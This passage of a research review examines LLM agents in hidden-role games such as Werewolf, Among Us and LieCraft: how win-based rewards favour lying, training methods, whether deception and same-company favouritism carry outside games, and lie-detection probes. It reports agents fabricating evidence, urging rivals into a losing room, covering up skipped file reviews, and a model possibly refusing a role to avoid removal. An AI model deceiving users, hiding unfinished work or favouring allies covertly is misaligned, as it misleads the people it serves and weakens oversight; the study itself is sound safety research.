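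Agents can also pick up favouritism by watching others. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, placed agents in groups with arbitrary names and had them share out points. When agents lost nothing by giving points away, the group name alone produced strong favouritism, typically about 6 points out of 10. When agents could keep the points, this fell to about 2, and what they had seen their group do mattered more. All 15 OpenAI models tested came to favour the other group after reading a history in which their own group did so, although nobody had told them whom to favour. In a hidden-role game, an agent might defend its partner because it has seen werewolves defend each other, regardless of its own aim.

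A better experiment would vary the agent's aim and the advice it receives separately. Researchers could replay a saved Werewolf game, as suggested earlier, with the agent playing a suspected werewolf's partner. In half of the replays, the agent would win with the werewolves as usual. In the other half, it would learn that it now wins with the villagers. Within each half, the prompt would include advice to protect the suspected werewolf, advice to vote against that player, or no advice.

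The most informative case is a werewolf's former partner who now wins with the villagers but is instructed to protect the werewolf. An agent that follows its aim should vote against its old partner, while one that follows the instruction should defend them. The replays without advice would show whether the agent can work out whom to help from its aim alone. To measure the effect of habit, researchers could make the same change early in some games and late in others, and repeat it with an agent that has never played as a werewolf.

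The instruction must be a real instruction, not another rule of the game. In *The Secret Agenda*, a law forbids lying, but nothing enforces it and the incoming president can pardon offenders. A player who lies may be treating the law as part of the game, so the lie doesn't show that the player put its aim above an order. Researchers should also judge loyalty by votes and night actions, because the misaligned players in Fauchard and colleagues' games sounded much like the other players.

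## Training agents to win as a team

Most agents described so far run on a language model that doesn't learn from the games it plays. Researchers steer it with prompts, and its other habits, including when it lies, come from earlier training on other material. An agent trained on the game itself plays many games, and an algorithm makes the choices that preceded good results more likely. If claiming to be the Seer tends to win games for a werewolf, the agent will do it more often, without anyone having to suggest it.

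### A reward with no term for truth

The simplest reward gives every member of a team the same score at the end of the game:

R = +1 if the team wins, −1 if it loses.

Suppose a player in situation h, which covers its role and everything it has seen and heard, makes a statement m. Training makes m more or less likely according to its advantage,

A(h, m) = 2 × [P(win | h, m) − P(win | h)],

where P(win | h) is the team's chance of winning if the player acts as it usually does. The factor of 2 appears because a win and a loss are two points apart. Nothing in the formula depends directly on whether m is true. A true or false statement becomes more common if the team wins more often after it than after the player's usual choice.

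For example, suppose player 3, the Seer, has checked player 6 and found no werewolf. Player 3 also suspects player 2, and such suspicions are right 60% of the time. Six players are alive, two of them werewolves. The following numbers are invented:

- If the village votes out a werewolf today, it wins 70% of games. Otherwise it wins 10%.
- If player 3 truthfully calls player 2 suspicious, the village follows half the time. The rest of the time it votes at random and hits a werewolf in one case out of three.
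- If player 3 falsely claims to have checked player 2 and found a werewolf, the village follows 90% of the time.

Following player 3 gives the village a 46% chance of winning (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1), and a random vote gives it 30%. The village therefore wins 38% of games after the truthful statement and about 44% after the lie, so training favours the lie. If player 3's suspicions were right only 20% of the time, the village would win 26% of games after the truthful statement and 23% after the lie. Training would then discourage the lie, but only because the accusation is usually wrong.

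The same reward can favour honesty. Villagers hold scattered pieces of true information and often win by sharing them, and a Seer caught inventing a result may not be believed again. But the reward has no separate term for honesty or loyalty. It favours honesty only when that raises the chance of winning, and it favours defending a teammate or voting them out, whichever wins more games.

The result of a game is also a noisy measure of the value of one statement. If a true report raises the village's chance of winning from 40% to 45%, the difference reaches two standard errors only after nearly 800 games with the report and as many without it. Teammates share the score, so a player is rewarded for a foolish remark whenever the team wins despite it.

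### Picking from a model's own suggestions

Zelai Xu and colleagues left the language model, GPT-3.5, unchanged and trained a small network to choose among its suggestions. After the deduction step described earlier, GPT-3.5 proposes three candidate actions. It writes speeches one at a time, with an instruction to make each strategically different from the earlier ones. A program converts the situation and the candidates into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the network uses these to give each candidate a probability.

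In each training game, the network controlled four of the seven players. The other three came from a pool of earlier versions of the network and prompted agents with fixed styles, such as a quiet werewolf who follows the crowd. An agent that plays only against itself can learn tactics that fail against other players.

Each player on the winning team earned 100 points, and each player on the losing team lost 100. Smaller bonuses sped up learning. For example, the Doctor earned 5 points for a successful rescue, and a villager earned 1 for voting for a werewolf. No bonus or penalty depended on what a player said.

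Against copies of itself, the complete agent won 30% of games as the villagers and 70% as the werewolves. When GPT-3.5 chose among its own three candidates, without the trained network, it won 23% and 61%, about the same as with the deduction module alone. The extra candidates helped only when a trained network chose among them. A network trained only by self-play won 26% and 66%, but the difference from the complete agent is close to the margin of error. The complete agent's network also improved the play of models it had not trained with, raising GPT-4's win rate from 23% to 35%.

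The trained Doctor protected itself on the first night 94% of the time, compared with 62% for a prompted agent. Xu and colleagues consider self-protection the best choice for the team, because the Doctor is the only player it knows is not a werewolf. Behavior that would look selfish in another context can therefore come from a reward that consists mostly of team victory.

The trained werewolves also learned when to bluff. In one game, a werewolf spoke last. Nobody else had claimed to be the Seer, so it claimed the role and accused an innocent player, who had no chance to reply before the vote.

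Another test separated the effect of training speech from that of training other actions. With only its votes and night actions trained, the agent won 28% of games as the villagers and 66% as the werewolves. Training its speech too added two points for the villagers and four for the werewolves. Xu and colleagues suggest that the werewolves gained more because they need to invent something convincing, while villagers can simply be honest. That explanation would fit the reward, but the margins of error are three to five points, so the test doesn't establish it.

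### Turning speech into a limited set of moves

A network that only picks from a model's suggestions can't find a strategy that the model never suggests. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, address this with Latent Space Policy Optimization, which changes the language model as well. It repeats three steps:

1. The model, Llama-3-8B, plays against itself and writes several different speeches at each turn. A program sorts each role's speeches into groups with similar meanings.
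2. The groups replace free speech, which leaves a simplified game with a limited number of moves. The program solves this game with counterfactual regret minimization, the poker method that DeepRole used.
3. The solution shows which of the model's speeches were better moves. The researchers fine-tune the model to prefer those, and it then produces new kinds of speech for the next round.

In the second step, the program keeps a running total, called regret, for every move a:

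new regret(a) = old regret(a) + value of a − value of the current strategy.

A high total means the agent should have chosen the move more often. Xu, Gu and colleagues write that their fine-tuning prefers speeches with lower regret, which would be the worse ones under this formula. They presumably reverse the sign when fine-tuning.

At first, the werewolves mostly hid their role or claimed another one, and some accidentally admitted to being werewolves. With training, the admissions disappeared and new kinds of speech appeared, in which werewolves claimed to be the Seer and invented results, or defended a partner and directed suspicion elsewhere. The same procedure taught the Seer to accuse a werewolf as soon as it had found one and to ask all the villagers to vote together.

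But the groups don't separate true claims from false ones. A Seer's real result and an invented one can have almost the same wording, so they may end up in the same group, and the solver would treat them as a single move.

Over three rounds, the agent's win rate against its final version rose from 54% to 73% as the werewolves and from 18% to 27% as the villagers. The villagers' accuracy at identifying werewolves rose from 59% to 72%. Against the same opponent, the earlier agent made by Zelai Xu and colleagues won 69% of games as the werewolves and 25% as the villagers. The reported margins of around ten points are too wide to show that Xu, Gu and colleagues' method is better than the earlier one. In a separate test after one round, the fine-tuned model won 70% of games as the werewolves and 30% as the villagers, compared with 63% and 25% for a version that used the solved strategy without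 fine-tuning.

### Judging each speech and action

Researchers can also reduce the noise by judging individual choices. For *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first had 17 experienced players play 331 games and explain their decisions in writing. The researchers trained models to imitate this play in a nine-player game with three werewolves. The models then played alongside a varied pool of other agents, and the researchers labelled each speech, vote or night action as desirable or unacceptable. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) used these labels to make desirable choices more likely and unacceptable ones less likely. KTO can learn from single examples, whereas many similar methods need a better and a worse answer to the same prompt.

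The labels came from three sources. Fixed rules labeled actions such as poisoning a werewolf as good. Speeches were judged by the votes, since a player whom the village voted out had probably spoken badly. A strong language model such as GPT-4o also checked whether speeches contradicted themselves or the facts of the game.

The third check comes closest to measuring truthfulness. However, the models' study material included expert tips on impersonating the Seer as a werewolf, so the check was presumably meant to catch accidental errors rather than useful lies. The second source can even penalize honesty. If player 3 truthfully exposes a werewolf and the village votes out player 3 instead, the true report counts as a bad speech.

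The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, had an average win rate of 61% across its opponents after KTO, compared with 54.6% before KTO and 49.6% for GPT-4o. Each average includes a fixed 50% for the model against itself. Against an agent based on Wu and colleagues' Thinker, the KTO model won 53 of 100 games, which is practically even.

Ye and colleagues tested their choices on a 14-billion-parameter model:

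- With labels for individual choices, the model averaged 54.5%. When every choice in a won game counted as desirable and every choice in a lost game as unacceptable, it averaged 45.8%, less than the 49.6% it had before KTO.
- In a separate comparison, training with varied opponents gave 53.4% and self-play gave 48.3%. The self-play version did better against the model it had started from (62% against 52%) but much worse against GPT-4o (44% against 63%).

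The advantage shrank in a version with a Hunter, who can shoot someone when leaving the game, instead of the Guard. The large model averaged 56.3% and GPT-4o 56.0%, and GPT-4o won 54% of the games between the two.

### Playing with and against people

Skill against other programs might not carry over to people. Zelai Xu and colleagues recruited 160 participants for text games in which everyone knew which players were AI. They compared how often a person, their trained agent and a prompted agent won when each played in the same seat. The other six players were either all copies of the trained agent or all people.

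| Player in the seat | With six trained agents: villager | With six trained agents: werewolf | With six people: villager | With six people: werewolf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted agent | 25% | 61% | 29% | 54% |
| Trained agent | 30% | 70% | 36% | 67% |
| Person | 28% | 67% | 38% | 66% |

The trained agent did about as well as a person in every column, even though it hadn't trained with people. But each figure comes from 100 games, and the margins in the games with six people are five to eight points. One player out of seven also has limited control over the result, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference in skill. The researchers chose participants for fluency in English, not experience with Werewolf.

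Ye and colleagues tested their large model with 14 people who had each played more than 1,000 games. When the model controlled one whole team and people controlled the other, it won five of ten games as the villagers and seven of ten as the werewolves. Twelve wins in 20 games is consistent with a true win rate of about 36% to 81%. In another 30 games with mixed teams, the model's win rate was 61.8% and the people's averaged 54%, a difference that is also within the margin of error.

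People play both with and against the model in these games, but the win rates don't measure how well people and the model work together, since a person might win alongside an agent whose speeches they ignored.

The players in both kinds of game also had to judge whether each of the others was a person or an AI. They were right about the KTO model 48.9% of the time and about GPT-4o 76.6% of the time. They were right about the model only 53.0% of the time even before KTO, so most of its resemblance to human players probably came from imitating experts rather than from learning to win.

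### Informing listeners or persuading them

The methods above mostly judge speech by its effect on votes and victories. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) measure listeners' beliefs directly. Their game resembles Among Us, with four crewmates and one impostor moving through a grid of rooms. Before each discussion and after each message, the program asks every living crewmate whom they would vote for and records the probability they give each player.

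Crewmates learn to listen by predicting the impostor, q. The program knows the right answer and applies the loss

L = −log P(q | everything the crewmate has seen and heard),

which is large when a crewmate gives the true impostor a low probability. To train speaking, the program adds up the living crewmates' probabilities for the true impostor. If this total is B before a message and B′ after it, the speaker's reward is

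r = B′ − B.

Suppose three crewmates assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 to the true impostor, so B is 0.9. If a crewmate's message raises the first two to 0.6 and 0.7, B′ is 1.5 and the speaker earns 0.6. The sign is reversed for an impostor, which earns points by making the crewmates less accurate.

This reward tracks the truth more closely than a win-or-lose score does, because a crewmate who convinces everyone of a false conclusion loses points. But it covers only the impostor's identity, so a crewmate can still gain by supporting a correct accusation with false evidence. Suppose Green is the impostor and a crewmate saw Green walking away from the body. Reporting that might earn 0.2, while falsely claiming to have watched Green commit the murder might earn 0.6.

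Sarkar and colleagues found that their trained crewmates named the impostor and described relevant movements, but often made up evidence to get the right player voted out. In one discussion, Player Green said that Red had killed Blue. The victim was Purple, and Blue was alive and spoke next. The group voted out Red, who was the impostor.

Such a statement may be a mistake rather than a lie. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and Sarkar and colleagues say they can't tell whether small models remember events poorly. The reward is the same in both cases, and the researchers recommend training for truthfulness in future work.

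Listeners offer some protection, because training penalizes them for trusting accusations that are usually wrong. If most accusations are right, though, they can learn to treat "I saw Green kill Purple" as a strong way of saying "I suspect Green". They then learn the speaker's conclusion but are misled about the evidence. Two crewmates with the same weak clue could sound like two eyewitnesses. A better test would also involve asking listeners where each player had been and comparing their answers with the game log.

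Crewmates trained with the full method won about twice as many games as those trained with reinforcement learning alone. Most of the improvement came from training crewmates to listen. The speaking reward added relatively little, and crewmates already tended to share their suspicions without it. After several rounds of training against impostors that also adapted, the crewmates won 51–56% of games.

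In an earlier version, the crewmates learned to win without sharing any information. They all stayed silent and voted out the only player who spoke, the impostor. This produced nearly perfect results at first, but would fail against any impostor who knew the rule. Sarkar and colleagues prevented such private conventions by including one crewmate whose behaviour never changed.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also separates reading other players from influencing them. Its reward for influence compares what an agent wanted other players to do with what those players did next. For agents on the good side, it counts votes against werewolves. A similar reward can train a player to protect the werewolf. In one experiment, the trained player was a Minion, who knows the werewolf and wins with it, and the reward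 counted votes drawn toward another player. The Minion's success rate rose with all five models tested, by about 2 to 29 percentage points.

Influence without good judgement can also hurt an agent's own team. Before any training, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to plan its influence on others, and its win rate on the good side fell from 21% to 12%. When they also asked it to work out the others' roles, its win rate rose to 34%. Their full training reward penalizes revealing private team knowledge in public, so a true statement can lower the agent's reward. They warn that rewarding persuasion may increase an agent's influence without making people's beliefs more accurate.

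### Training on victory and playing new games

It is unclear how reliably agents learn from wins and losses alone. When Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained agents this way in six games, the Werewolf agents briefly won about 88% of games but ended at 38%, and the Avalon agents improved from about 23% to 39%. When rewarded instead for reading and influencing other players, their villagers learned to win nearly all their nine-player Werewolf games. They also won 72–96% of games against nine other models.

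He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, had more success with a win-or-lose reward plus a small penalty for replies the program could not read. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on Werewolf and two games about secret words. They first trained it to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. Then it played one seat, alongside teammates that weren't being trained, against the larger Gemma-3-27B.

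The program plays each deal of the roles eight times and scores each game against the other seven. If the model wins six games and loses two, every turn in the six wins scores about +0.58 and every turn in the two losses about −1.73. A lie in a winning game gets the same positive score as an honest report. Comparing games with the same deal removes the effect of luck in who got which role. Each update uses 288 games. This setup and the earlier imitation may explain why the training was more stable than in the other study.

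He and colleagues then had the model control a whole team against Gemma-3-27B. The three new games were Resistance, Spyfall and Chameleon. In the last two, one hidden player tries to blend in without knowing a secret the others share.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Three trained games | Three new games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Prompt with strategy notes by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
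| Imitation of winners | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Imitation, then 180 updates from results | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| Imitation, then 240 updates from results | 85.6% | 44.7% |

Prompting added about 6 points on average. Imitation helped a lot in the trained games but hardly at all in the new ones, so the transfer came from learning through play. GPT-4o, a much larger model, had win rates of 58.1% and 57.8% against the same opponent.

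The 54.4% figure for the new games is somewhat inflated because He and colleagues chose the stopping point that gave the best result in those games. A second run reached 51.4% after 60 updates but fell to 38.1% after 180. Ten further runs, with half as many games per update, averaged 45.8% after 240 updates, and all ended ahead of imitation alone. A typical gain over imitation is therefore closer to 6 percentage points than to 15.

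Some of the apparent transfer in the best result probably also came from habitual sabotage, which had little to do with conversation. After 180 updates, spies in Resistance played a failure card 98% of the time, compared with 64% after imitation. After 240 updates, that rate had fallen to 60%, and the spies won 27 of 60 games, down from 52 at 180 updates.

The improvement in finding hidden players is more convincing. In the new games, the majority side's votes went to a hidden player 47% of the time after imitation, 64% after 180 updates and 65% after 240. The majority side also improved against Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had not met in training, with its win rate across all six games rising from 40.8% to 57.2%. The hidden side's win rate against Qwen3.8-27B stayed at 37.5%, although it had risen from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma-3-27B. The model seems to have learned ways of deceiving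 that worked mainly on its training opponent.

Seers reported the results of their checks in 63% of their speeches, up from 35%, and the villagers voted together more often. In one game, three villagers repeated most of the Seer's speech word for word. One of them, Shirley, even repeated the complaint that others were "pushing for Shirley to be targeted". All four voted out a werewolf. The villagers coordinated effectively, but they may not have checked the Seer's reasoning. Since the same model played the whole team, copying may also have helped teammates recognise one another. Games with teams of different models would show how much of the advantage remains.

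The way hidden players deceived others also changed. They accused someone they knew to be innocent in 34% of their speeches, up from 22% after imitation, while other known falsehoods fell from 13% to 8%. The figures for other falsehoods leave out one of the secret-word games, where players routinely lie about their own word. Both kinds of statement are insincere, but a suspicion is hard to disprove from the game record.

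Better results in new games show that some skill transfers, but not that an agent has learned to be honest with its allies. A Seer may report its checks because it has learned to inform its team, or only because such reports win votes. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by looking at trained Seers that strongly suspect a player they haven't checked. If these Seers invent checks when doing so would win more votes, they were reporting honestly before only because it helped them win.

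## Whether deception and loyalty carry over outside the game

Lying to the villagers is part of the werewolf's role, so a model's lies in that role don't by themselves show how it behaves outside the game. Three separate questions are whether models deceive when similar incentives appear outside a game, whether training on a game makes them less honest in other work, and whether they favour partners that no rule has assigned to them.

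### The same rules with a different story

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the story around a hidden-role game affects models' willingness to deceive. At the start of each of three missions, five players secretly choose to be cooperators or defectors, and the defectors learn what everyone chose. Players then secretly play cards that help or harm the mission, discuss the results, and may accuse somebody at the end. Harmful cards don't prove that anyone defected, because five cooperators playing as well as possible still have about a 9% chance of playing three in a mission. Each player has a separate score.

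Unlike a werewolf, a LieCraft player can avoid deceiving anybody. But Olson and colleagues designed the scoring so that, by their calculation, defecting earns more points on average than cooperating.

The game keeps the same rules across ten stories. In the default story, the players are adventurers on a fantasy quest. In the hospital story, defectors secretly change which patients get priority, and in the insurance story, they try to deny as many claims as possible. The table shows how often seven of the 12 models chose to defect.

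| Model | Fantasy | Hospital | Finance | Insurance | All ten stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 3% | 10% | 1% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 16% | 61% | 3% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 | 88% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 | 20% | 19% | 58% | 3% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 64% | 85% | 0% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 71% | 87% | 77% | 80% |

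Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models willingly take on unethical roles. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evidence comes almost entirely from two stories, the fantasy quest and one about criminals. The criminal story reverses the roles, so defecting seems to mean helping the police. Claude defected 26% of the time in that story. In the other eight stories, it defected in at most 2% of its choices.

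The story affected how often most of the models defected, but a more serious setting did not always make them more careful. Nine of the 12 defected less often in the hospital story than in the fantasy one. However, the average defection rate was higher in the finance story (46%) than in the fantasy story (40%), and Gemma 3 27B defected in 88% of its choices in a story about policing.

Safety training probably explains some of the cooperation. When Olson and colleagues tested copies of the open models altered to stop refusing requests, the DeepSeek and Gemma copies defected much more often than the originals, and the Qwen and Llama copies somewhat more often.

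The defectors' successful deceptive speech rarely involved outright lies. GPT-4o sorted it by type, and false statements made up 9% of it for one DeepSeek model, 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and none for the other ten models. The rest was mostly persuasion and shifting blame.

Even the hospital version still has cards, votes and a score, so a model can easily recognise it as a game.

### Deceiving without a hidden role

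*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) also removed the roles. A model secretly picks A or B and sends the other player a message, and then the other player picks. In the competitive version, the model earns points if the two choices match, and the other player earns them if they differ. A model that has picked A can gain by claiming to have picked B, because a player who believes this will pick A. The basic prompt doesn't mention deception.

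All 18 models, most of them now old, misstated their choice in at least some conditions. Eleven did so significantly more often in the competitive version than in one where every outcome was worth zero, and also more often when their message could still influence the other player than when it arrived too late, and simple confusion wouldn't produce these differences.

The highest misstatement rates were around 50%. At exactly that rate a message carries no information, so an experienced opponent would learn to ignore it. Reminding the models that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced misstatements in eight models and eliminated them in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still made them at a fairly high rate.

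*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on eight newer models. Four agents choose among four rooms, three of which contain food. An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points, two agents who share one get 1 point each, and a larger group gets nothing. An agent that chooses the fourth room, the "death room", loses a point. One agent knows which room is the death room, and nobody tells it to deceive the others.

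The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 games. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly enough to include staying silent, and they put only one game in their category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. But much of the behaviour was worse than silence, as the two Claude models usually proposed that another agent take the death room.

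In a second version, every agent knew that one of them had the information. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. But games in the false-statement category rose from one to 42, including 28 with Grok 4.6. In nearly all of them, the informed agent denied knowing anything. Judging from the transcripts, the others now pressed the informed agent to identify itself, so it had to admit what it knew or lie.

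These results are also partly due to the prompt, which instructs each agent to maximize its score and describes the informed agent's knowledge as secret, encouraging that agent to keep quiet. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that a model may take deception less seriously in a game than in real use.

In an experiment closer to ordinary work (Smyth and colleagues, 2026), agents asked to review a set of files skipped some of them in most runs, and usually then claimed a complete review or hid the omission. So models do deceive outside games, but these agents were covering up unfinished work, not trying to beat a rival. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the incentives of a hidden-role game would also lead agents to deceive in a workplace.

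### A role that some models refused

Some models have turned down a deceptive role even in a game. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes an experiment in the AI Village, a project in which 12 agents, each with its own computer, shared a group chat. The agents had to build a role-playing game together. Each day every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a 1 became a saboteur, who had to slip a reference to eggs into the game unnoticed. The others could vote out anyone they suspected.

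Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the role and gave ethical reasons, but Tekofsky suspects that it mainly wanted to avoid being voted out and losing its part in the project. Sonnet 4.5 refused the next day. Both models later rolled a 1 again and accepted the role without hesitation, and the others did not catch Sonnet 4.5's egg reference.

Neither explanation accounts for the change, because the rules and the risk of removal were the same both times. Between the two decisions, the agents had watched one another play and may have adopted whatever seemed normal in the group. It's hard to say more from only two models and two decisions each, but a single refusal is weak evidence of a stable principle. LieCraft's rates are more informative because they come from dozens of choices per model and story.

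Suspicion also affected the shared work. GPT-5 was quiet on the first day because of technical problems, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur. DeepSeek claimed to find the word "EGG" in the blank spaces of a script GPT-5 had written, and the agents unanimously voted GPT-5 out.

### Honesty with users after training on games

A study by He and colleagues tested directly whether training on hidden-role games changes how a model treats users. They trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolf and two word games, then ran it through 290 simulated conversations from AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a product's faulty zipper. GPT-6-Luna played the human and judged the answers.

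| Version of Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| Imitation of winners | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| Imitation, then 180 updates from results | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| Imitation, then 240 updates from results | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

The game-trained versions were truthful at least as often as the untrained model, and the differences between the imitation-trained version and the later ones could be due to chance. But learning from results made the model replace many outright falsehoods with partial lies, which conceal something or stay vague. As a hidden player in the games, it had similarly shifted from checkable falsehoods toward accusations that are hard to disprove, and He and colleagues think the same preference carried over. A customer who gets an evasive answer about the zipper may be no better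 off than one who hears a lie, and will have more trouble proving that the assistant misled them.

The experiment can't show that learning to deceive caused this. The model played both hidden and ordinary players, so it also learned to share information and coordinate votes. After learning from results, it failed to respond on about 4% of its turns. The training penalized drifting far from the starting model, which may have reduced side effects. A follow-up experiment could separate these influences by training one copy only as villagers, another only as werewolves, and a third on a cooperative game without hidden roles, then giving all three the same conversations.

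### What a few bad examples can teach

Other kinds of training can make a model broadly less honest. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on wrong medical advice, incorrect maths or insecure code. They used MASK, a test that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says without it. On one part of the test, the model's honesty score was 38.0 after training on bad medical advice and 55.1 after training on good advice. For maths, the scores were 34.3 and 56.9. Most combinations of training data and test showed a decline in honesty, but one showed an increase.

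When Hu and colleagues added wrong medical advice equal to 1% of an ordinary training set, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B fell by 25% relative to the original model. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by only 8%. On a second test, Llama's deception rate followed no clear pattern as the share of bad samples grew. It was 25.7% with no bad samples, 23.5% with a share of 20%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. The 1% result therefore comes from one small model on one test and is not a general threshold.

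Permitted bluffing is likely to teach a model something different from what these samples teach. A person who asks for medical advice expects the truth, and nothing in the training sample indicates that a false answer is acceptable. A model trained to give such answers may learn that misleading the people it serves is normal. In Werewolf, the prompt gives the model the role of werewolf, and every player knows that werewolves lie. In other games the same model may play a villager who gains by telling the truth. Training can therefore teach the model to lie when its role calls for it, rather than in conversation generally.

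Another experiment by Hu and colleagues more closely resembles training with a game's reward, because nobody wrote wrong answers on purpose. Simulated users talked to an AI therapist and rated it, and the researchers trained the model on the highest-rated conversations. Some users wanted support for harmful choices, such as a return to heavy drinking. The model's deception rate on the second test was 27.9% with no such users, 30.5% when they made up a tenth of users, 28.8% at a fifth, and 36.5% when they made up all of them. The increase was uneven, but it suggests that a reward for pleasing people can make a model less honest without any dishonest examples, and a reward for winning might do the same.

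### Is lying in a game a separate habit?

Models may plausibly learn to treat deception in games as specific to games. Olson and colleagues borrow the idea of a "magic circle", a space where players suspend ordinary social rules. A person who bluffs at poker isn't usually more likely to lie to a colleague, and a model trained on a lot of writing about games may make the same distinction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices in LieCraft fit this explanation well.

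This protects users only if the model can tell when it is in a game, and some ordinary work looks a lot like one. A sales assistant, like a player, may have rivals, private information and a goal to meet, such as a sales target.

Casey and colleagues found a connection between honesty inside and outside their game, Four Bridges. They applied two methods, which members of their team had helped develop without using the game, to Qwen3.6-27B. One shifts the model's internal activations in a direction associated with honesty, and the other trains the model to prefer honest answers even when its inputs are disturbed. The model behaved deceptively in 86% of games without either method, 0% with the first method at its strongest setting, and 6% with the second.

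The effect of these methods suggests that deception in the game isn't an entirely separate habit. But the result shows honesty carrying into a game, which doesn't imply that deception in a game carries over to other settings. The methods may also have weakened the model's ability to tell where bluffing is acceptable. With the strongest shift, the informed agent got a food room to itself in only 27% of games, down from 80%.

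### Ratings and detectors from Among Us

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) looks for a similar connection in a model's activations and also rates how well 18 models deceive. In its version of the game, five crewmates face two impostors. The prompt gives the rules but no example of a lie, so a model playing an impostor has to infer that deception is useful.

Each model has a "Deception Elo" based on its results as an impostor. The expected chance of winning for an impostor with rating Rᵢ against crewmates with an average rating of R꜀ is

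E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R꜀ − Rᵢ)/400)),

and after each game the rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1,600 against crewmates averaging 1,500 has an expected chance of 64%, so it gains about 12 points for a win and loses about 20 for a defeat. A similar rating covers play as a crewmate.

Over 2,054 games, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much better than the others as impostors but not as crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in AI is improving deception more than detection. However, the formula counts only wins, and an impostor can win without persuading anybody, for example by lasting until the game reaches its limit of 50 steps. To address this problem, Mirakhor designed a later benchmark that measures deception, detection and influence separately, based on what players believe during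 meetings. Even a perfect measure of deceptive skill wouldn't show how willing a model is to deceive, because the program assigns the impostor's role.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes on Phi-4, a Microsoft model, to detect lies. A linear probe takes the numbers that represent a piece of text at one layer of the network, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds them up to get a score for deception. They trained the main probe on a dataset built by telling a model to pretend to be honest or dishonest, which included no Among Us games. Its scores still separated lies from other statements and actions in the game with an AUC of 0.94, and deceptive from non-deceptive behaviour with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

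These numbers partly reflect role recognition, which is easier than lie detection. Crewmates almost never lied, and the deception label closely matched the impostor role, so a probe that only recognised when Phi-4 was playing an impostor would also have done well. A harder test would compare an impostor's lies with the same impostor's true statements, or use a game such as Werewolf, where the Seer may also lie.

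The training examples also involved pretence, so the probe may have learned to recognise a model playing a dishonest character. That can't be the whole explanation, because another probe performed well when trained only on correct and incorrect answers to factual questions that included no instruction to pretend.

So lies in Among Us and false answers elsewhere seem to have something in common inside the model. This is useful for monitoring, and it counts against the idea that deception in games is completely separate from other deception. But the probes describe what the model is doing at a given moment, and don't show that playing the game changed it or that it would lie to a user. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, also cite evidence that models may represent different forms of deception differently, so a probe that works on one form may miss another.

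Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tried to make a Llama model more honest when it played an impostor by changing internal features linked to honesty and deception. Small changes had no visible effect, and large ones made the model hallucinate. Casey and colleagues succeeded with a different method and a newer model, which suggests that the failure was specific to the earlier method or model.

### Allies that no rule assigned

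*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) is a game without teams, modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven models play, and in each of five rounds they talk privately in pairs, make public speeches and vote one player out. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the remaining two. Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and looked at final votes in which the two finalists came from different companies.

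Models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). This estimate accounts for some companies' models being more popular overall. OpenAI's models showed the strongest preference, at 15.7 points. The estimates for Google (10.4 points), xAI (7.5) and Anthropic (3.7) were not individually statistically significant.

Murphy gave the players anonymous labels, so a model couldn't look for its company's name. It may have recognised a familiar style, or it may have found a finalist's arguments convincing because it would have argued the same way, which wouldn't require loyalty. Models from one company might also have cooperated more smoothly earlier in the game, which would give an eliminated player a good reason to support a former partner. Researchers could check this by comparing voters who had made a pact with a finalist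 with voters who had not. They could also rewrite the final speeches in a neutral style to see how much of the preference depends on wording.

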